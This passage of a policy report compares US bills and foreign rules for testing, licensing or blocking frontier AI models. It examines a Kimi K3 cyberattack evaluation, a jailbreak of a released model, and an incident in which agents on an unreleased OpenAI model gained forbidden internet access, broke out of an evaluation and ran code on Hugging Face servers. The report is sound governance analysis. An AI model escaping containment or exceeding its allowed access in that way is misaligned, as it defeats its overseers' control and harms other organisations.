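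The institute's test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows what the institute can contribute and the limits of its influence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper published in August, summarises the assessment, which the institute carried out with CAISI. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps between the attacker and full control, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. In a separate test of 41 recent software flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

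The two bodies published these results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Neither body could have delayed the publication of the weights, even if the results had been worse.

### China: review before release

China requires companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before the public can use a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This includes almost any popular chatbot. The requirement is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. Officials can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and they can order a company that refuses to correct a violation to suspend its service.

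A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that the company must assess, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The test serves the purpose of Chinese officials, who regard political stability as part of national security, but it mainly measures what a model will say and is a poor guide to how well the model can break into a network.

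The measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have an accident like OpenAI's with a model it had never registered. Registration concerns services to the Chinese public, so it does not appear to prevent a company from publishing weights for foreigners to download.

China could use export law to restrict foreign access to its AI models. Since 2020, its list of restricted technologies has included some AI methods, such as personalised recommendation, and exporters need a licence for them. In October 2026 China proposed tighter controls on AI exports. If it extended licensing to model weights, it could keep future Chinese models in the country, but it could not recall the copies of Qwen or Kimi that foreigners already have. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries now treating Chinese open models as insurance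 against American restrictions would then lose access to later versions.

### Allied governments after the June order

The June order gave allied governments no notice and at first made no exception for them. Businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task, and customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president responded publicly that Europe could not rely on AI that another country might turn off without warning.

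These governments have few substitutes. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all 50 top-ranked models. Britain has strong researchers and plans to increase its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. But its leading supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

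Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise most countries against trying to train frontier models. A single training run is likely to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. For tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions, a country could instead run existing models on computers it controls. They recommend that governments and operators of critical infrastructure:

- use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback;
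- store the fallback's weights at home, with enough computing power to run them, and regularly practise switching over;
- negotiate with producing countries for published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and a remedy when access ends.

The advice on storage is sound, because a hosted copy of an open model can disappear as suddenly as a closed one. But following it is more expensive than it looks. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3. The advice on suppliers is harder to follow, since China is the only producing country besides the United States, and few allied governments would send sensitive data to a Chinese service. They would probably combine an American service with Chinese weights on their own machines. Even that arrangement may not be secure, because in July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese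 open-weight models.

For the United States and China, the paper recommends published rules for restricting a model, laws that define which uses need state control, and arrangements that keep allied cyber defenders connected when others lose access. Of the three, the last would have helped most in June, when cyber defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, because it feared, despite decades of alliance, that the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis.

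The comparison is imperfect because a satellite system lasts for many years, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within one, so a European rival would need constant reinvestment. The paper also generalises from a single order that lasted 18 days, as it acknowledges. But the June order showed what a supplier's government can do, and other governments have to plan for that.

### What each government can do about a model hosted abroad

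Suppose the model runs on servers in another country and people reach it over the internet. The four governments have very different options.

| Government | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ban transactions with services from a "foreign adversary"; restrict exports of chips to the data centre | The ban does not cover suppliers from friendly countries, and the exemption for informational materials may protect some services |
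| European Union | Demand records and access; have the provider restrict or withdraw the model; impose fines | Hard to enforce against a provider with no business or assets in the EU |
| Britain | Ask the developer for voluntary access | Sobel's clause would cover only data centres in Britain |
| China | Block a foreign service that breaks its rules | Users can sometimes get around the block |

The EU has the most complete set of powers on paper. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. They should work well against OpenAI or Anthropic, which have many European customers to lose, but a small Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights and sells nothing in Europe could ignore a fine.

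Withdrawal from a market also protects only against users in that market. If a criminal in Brazil used a model in Virginia to attack a hospital in Lyon, the Commission could have the model withdrawn from the EU, but the attack would continue. Only the developer or the American authorities could stop it at the source. Allied governments therefore depend on the United States both to switch off a dangerous model and to leave a useful one running. The access agreements that Woodward and Rogoyski propose could cover both.

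## Proposed US laws to license or block frontier models

As of early December 2026, no American statute clearly lets officials test a new frontier model and keep it off the market if it is too dangerous. Four proposals would create such a power: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act, and AEGIS, a draft that Anthropic has circulated to lawmakers. Their most basic difference is whether a developer could release a model if the government did nothing. MONITOR would require a license before release, so the model would stay off the market. FRONTIER and AEGIS would only let officials block a model, so the developer could go ahead. SAFE combines compulsory tests with a power to block.

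### From the 2025 testing bill to four rival texts

OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but Washington then turned against regulation. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing. Their bill would have required developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

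Hawley and Blumenthal also wanted the tests to give Congress empirical data for future oversight, which was one of the stated purposes of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Within 360 days, the department would have had to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency. It would also have studied whether AI could reach superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis, notes that the options for preventing or managing superintelligence included even nationalisation.

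The 2026 texts would set up a permanent system without waiting for such a study. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Seven weeks later they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block models and a duty of care for AI companies. Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR the next day.

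*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) analyses AEGIS. The table combines both articles with the July text of FRONTIER and the SAFE sponsors' statement. A dash marks a detail that these sources do not give.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
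| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties for the biggest developers | Advanced models | Frontier models | Frontier models |
| Who evaluates | Private evaluators licensed by Commerce | Independent verification organizations | Government staff inside the companies | Private evaluators that certify themselves |
| Trigger for blocking | Imminent catastrophic risk | Lack of approval | Unacceptable danger; for emergency orders, serious and immediate danger | Commerce convinces a court of the risk |
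| Who decides | Commerce secretary | New regulator in Commerce | Commerce secretary | Federal court |
| Role of courts | Review after a final order | — | — | Approval before any block |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day for most violations and $10 million a day for defying an order; prison for wilful defiance | — | Civil penalties; liability for models' unintended actions | — |
| Internal use | Covered | — | Tests before it begins | Provisions on containment failure and automated AI research |
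| State law | July text overrides state frontier laws; November revision keeps stronger ones | Keeps stronger laws | Keeps stronger laws | Overrides state frontier laws |
| Start | Emergency orders at once; compulsory evaluators after about 18 months | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | — |

### FRONTIER: private evaluators and emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House (H.R. 9925), would sort developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model above the bill's threshold would have to publish a report on it by its release and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours.

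The middle tier covers companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and earned more than $50 million. They would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay an outside auditor each year to check that they do. The top tier starts at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. These companies would also need an independent verification organization to judge whether the plan is good enough.

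The evaluator passes a company if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. For example, a model might have a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. The company could pass if the model's expected benefits were $50 billion, but could fail if the model were less useful and carried the same risk. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, which gives the evaluator a lot of discretion.

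Evaluators would report at least every six months, and the company would have 14 days to describe how it will respond. The bill does not itself require the company to make the repairs the evaluator recommends. But an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a new finding. An order can apply to particular users or functions, and it must state what would end it. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It binds the developer and people who knowingly act with the developer, so it would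 probably not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights.

Another clause makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause seems designed to prevent a repeat of the June 2026 export order, but it might not, because it covers only restrictions imposed for that reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had justified the export order by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A later secretary could give the same reason and argue that the clause does not apply.

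The July text would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Trahan reversed this in November. Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision she outlined in a 19 November summary would keep more protective state laws and displace weaker ones, but that no bill text had followed a week later. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three bills they compare, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

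### MONITOR: approval before release

Schiff's bill would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach, in which companies submit models for review under a nominally voluntary framework.

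Senator Schiff argued in October that AI companies need compulsory rules because they face a "collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A developer that spends three extra months on safety falls behind one that does not, even if both would prefer to be careful. A licence removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers, because all of them must pass the same review before releasing a model.

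### SAFE: government testers and limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal deployment or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill also includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). SAFE is the only one of the three December bills with formal support from both parties, as its backers include Maloy, a Utah Republican.

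Its most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same, until people can no longer follow the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

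A limit on inputs would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities. Suppose CAISI let a company increase the computation in its largest training run by half each year. A company that used 10²⁷ operations one year could use 1.5 × 10²⁷ the next, and inspectors could check its use against records of chips and electricity. But better algorithms would let the company progress faster within the limit, and automated researchers might be good at finding them. A limit on capabilities would deal with this only if CAISI had a measure of capability that companies could not manipulate.

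Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a simpler way to slow AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes an outline of 30 November that includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Inspectors would need access to the company's logs to check this but would not need to measure intelligence. Representative Greg Casar considers a slowdown insufficient and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

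A US law to license or block frontier models would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free to catch up. CAISI's 2026 estimates put two leading Chinese models six to eight months behind the American frontier. If a 90-day wait delayed the whole American industry by that long, it would erase a good part of such a lead, and repeated waits could erase all of it. Amodei accepts some of this risk but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

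### AEGIS: a court decides first

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. Hashim reports that the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

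The draft requires outside evaluations, but evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. The draft would override the state laws that FRONTIER originally targeted and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim finds it better than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, but weaker overall.

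Anthropic has changed its position since the leak. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's outline called for evaluators embedded in companies and for government authority to block models that fail safety tests. AEGIS is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would accept in December, although it remains the clearest written model for requiring a court's approval first.

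### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser's plan for a new agency built around CAISI falls between AEGIS and a broad executive power. The agency would have to hold a 72-hour emergency review before issuing any temporary order, give the company a written decision within 30 days, and make its remedy proportionate to the danger.

The sequence has an advantage over FRONTIER's because the people who test models would examine the evidence before anyone gave an order. FRONTIER never requires a technical assessment before a provisional order, and requires one before a final order only if the secretary has published assessment methods. Rasser's 72 hours would be too long if an attack were already under way, so an agency of this kind would probably need authority to impose a very short hold while it continued its review.

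### A reported jailbreak of a released model

Suppose that outside researchers report a way past a released model's safeguards, as Amazon's did with Fable 5.

Under FRONTIER, the developer might not have to report the jailbreak at all. The incidents it must report are tampering with or theft of weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophe. Commerce could still hear from the researchers or from the company's evaluator, which has seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The secretary could issue a provisional order the same day, without warning the company if the danger left no time for that. Had Commerce served such an order on 12 June, the procedure would have had these deadlines:

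| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Company asks for a hearing | 22 June |
| Commerce decides after the hearing | 22 July |
| Provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it | 27 July |
| Final order issued on 27 July lapses, unless renewed | 25 October |

No court could review the provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one, except on certain constitutional claims. The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under FRONTIER it could have ended without a judge considering whether it was lawful.

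However, the government might not have met the bill's test, which would have required it to find a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic said other models could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. But an identical answer from GPT-5.5 would not exempt Fable 5, because the bill excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". Anthropic could still point to a different clause, which covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

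MONITOR would apply its main control earlier, while a model awaits approval. That might not have changed much in June, because the government had reportedly helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. A reviewer can learn of a jailbreak days after approving a model. The regulator's usefulness would then depend on how quickly it could suspend the approval and whether it could require a repair while the model stayed online.

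Under SAFE, the evaluators inside the company could reproduce the jailbreak within hours and tell the secretary whether it posed a serious and immediate danger, in which case the secretary could halt the model. If CAISI's testers rated the safeguards as highly as Anthropic says they did in June, the secretary would struggle to defend a halt order that ignored their judgment. The bill's liability rule would probably matter little here, because a model that answers a user's request for exploit code is not acting on its own.

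AEGIS would leave the model online until a court ruled, unless the company withdrew it voluntarily. Federal judges can act within days in an emergency, but Commerce would have to present evidence, and on the first day in June it gave Anthropic only a verbal account. Commerce would probably have lost, or had to spend the weekend preparing a better case. Rasser's agency would have had to answer by Monday evening, 15 June, and would most likely have ordered a better filter.

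### An unreleased model that escapes a test

The second situation resembles the July breach of Hugging Face, in which agents running mainly on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an evaluation.

FRONTIER handles this better than the AI Kill Switch Act. It covers internal use, and its exclusion for tests applies only to deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke, so a loss of control counts even during a test. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents with forbidden internet access. If that was a "loss of control", which the bill does not define, Commerce would have received a report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

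A report would not have given the secretary the power to stop the work. Agents that leave each other notes and reach the internet do not obviously threaten 50 lives or $1 billion in property. The argument for an emergency order would have been much stronger by mid-July, when the agents were running their own code on another company's servers, because the bill expressly covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. An order could have taken effect as early as 20 July, when officials learned which company to serve it on. It would also have covered modified versions of the model, including any that OpenAI had overlooked.

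MONITOR's licence would have come too late, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. A company has no reason to seek pre-release approval for a system it plans to use only internally. Unless Schiff's bill also restricts internal use, OpenAI would not have needed to apply for a licence for that model.

As written, SAFE fits this case best. Its evaluators would already have been on site, and they would have had to test the model before OpenAI deployed it internally. But the first unauthorised internet access happened in training runs, before most people would call a model deployed, so the evaluators would have needed access to training alerts as well as finished models. With that access, they could have disputed the 27 June decision to let the run continue, two weeks before the attack, and asked the secretary for an emergency halt. Afterwards, Hugging Face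 could have used the bill's liability rule, which makes developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against others.

AEGIS's provisions on containment failure might have produced an earlier warning, but Commerce would still have needed a court to stop the model. The attack ended a week before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose model was responsible, so no petition could have been ready in time. Rasser's agency would have faced the same problem unless OpenAI had told it about the alert of 27 June. If it had, a 72-hour review would have ended on 30 June, 11 days before the attack began.

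### How much danger should justify a block?

FRONTIER's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is very high for a law that lets officials act before any harm occurs. A model that helped criminals shut down one hospital's computers might kill ten people and cause $200 million in damage, yet the secretary could not use the emergency section. Lost share value does not count towards the $1 billion. Most AI incidents in 2026 were far below these thresholds.

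Supporters of a high threshold can reply that the test concerns a risk of such harm, so officials do not have to wait for casualties. The AI Kill Switch Act sets lower figures, ten deaths or $100 million, but its provision on physical and economic harm applies only after that much damage has occurred. A high threshold also limits how a hostile official can use the power, and the rest of the bill that contains it still covers smaller dangers through audits, incident reports and fines.

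The last part of that reply is weak, because an evaluator can recommend a repair for a danger below the threshold, but the bill does not require the company to make it. If the company failed to respond to the evaluator, the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could sue for a fine. It is unclear whether they could sue over an unsatisfactory response. Rasser's graduated remedies would fill this gap better than a lower threshold would, because officials could order a better filter for a moderate danger and reserve suspension for a grave one.

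### Should a court have to approve a block?

The Pentagon's designations and the June export order gave Anthropic good reasons to want a judge involved early. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI quoted by Hashim, says the draft shows that Anthropic is more worried about rules being enforced against it than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. That is a fair criticism of the company's motives, but it does not answer the argument for involving a judge early, which is that an official who can switch off a product used by millions may also use that power to punish its maker.

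The critics' better objection is that AEGIS biases the decision against blocking a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The court must also decide "without deference", so a judge with no technical staff would have to choose between the department's experts and the developer's, who know the model far better. Hashim argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

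FRONTIER goes too far the other way by keeping nearly all challenges out of court until a final order. It would be better to let the secretary act immediately and require a judge to review the provisional order within about a week. The model would be offline while the danger was most uncertain, and the company would not have to wait 45 days for an independent opinion.

### Who should evaluate the models?

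Both FRONTIER and AEGIS let the developer choose and pay its evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors under AEGIS to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An auditor who gave an unwelcome opinion would lose customers to more lenient auditors, who would have no licence to lose.

FRONTIER's licensing of evaluators would reduce this problem. The department would set rules on conflicts of interest, and it would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. An evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the flaw and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make, which would give evaluators a strong reason to record every doubt.

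Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, favours a competitive market because fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. He hopes for verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to Capitol Releases. FRONTIER makes them only partly accountable. They can lose their licences, but victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take the work without some protection, but the bill would protect even careless evaluators from having to compensate victims.

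The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar blueprint, doubts that a private market for assessments is necessary. It suggests that the government could assess the roughly five frontier laboratories itself, perhaps faster and more independently. SAFE takes this approach, which depends on CAISI having enough staff to keep pace with every release. The institute warns that a requirement for government assessment is only as strong as the agency's capacity. If CAISI cannot finish its tests on time, it must either delay safe models or allow the release of untested ones.

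### Abuse, delay and the case for licensing

The best argument for a licence is that some mistakes are permanent. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and a hosted model can reveal a dangerous method within hours. Blocking laws rely on somebody noticing the danger in time, while a licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the most about the model. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits but not necessarily licences, told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. If she is right, officials will increasingly be unable to prove that a model is dangerous, so it will matter a great deal whether the burden of proof falls on them or on the developer.

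A licence is also easier to abuse than an emergency order, because an official can hurt a company by not answering its application. A regulator who disliked a developer's politics could keep asking for more tests while a competitor's model went on sale. A good licensing law would therefore need published criteria, a deadline, and quick access to a court if the regulator missed it. Defenders of MONITOR can fairly respond that companies already wait for official approval without any of those protections, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

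FRONTIER includes safeguards against abuse, but they have gaps. The secretary must explain a final order in writing, publish it, and send every order to Congress within three days. The secretary must also consult the new under secretary for AI security, but can ignore the advice. The secretary may also choose the officer who conducts the company's hearing. Before a final order, the bill allows constitutional challenges only to the emergency section itself or to the secretary's authority. A company that accepted that the law was constitutional but argued that one order punished it for its speech, as Anthropic argued against the Pentagon, might have to wait for a final order.

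Both bills would also be slow to take effect. Most of SAFE would start 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest weakness. FRONTIER would not be much faster. Commerce would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable evaluator received its licence before evaluations became compulsory. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027 and Commerce used all its time, that might not happen until late August 2028. Agencies need time to hire testers and write rules they can defend in court, but Congress could require the largest companies to give CAISI access in the meantime.

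State laws could cover part of that gap, which is one reason the fight over them matters. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls FRONTIER's parent draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state laws. An early federal law with weak rules could remove state protections and leave Congress feeling that it had dealt with the matter. Companies reply that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow and that models cross state lines. The three December bills would let states go further despite that cost.

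None of the bills was close to a final vote in early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that FRONTIER was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for the floor in December. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Any licensing or blocking law will therefore need some Republican votes in the Senate, plus either the signature of a president who prefers voluntary commitments or enough Republican votes in both chambers to override a veto.
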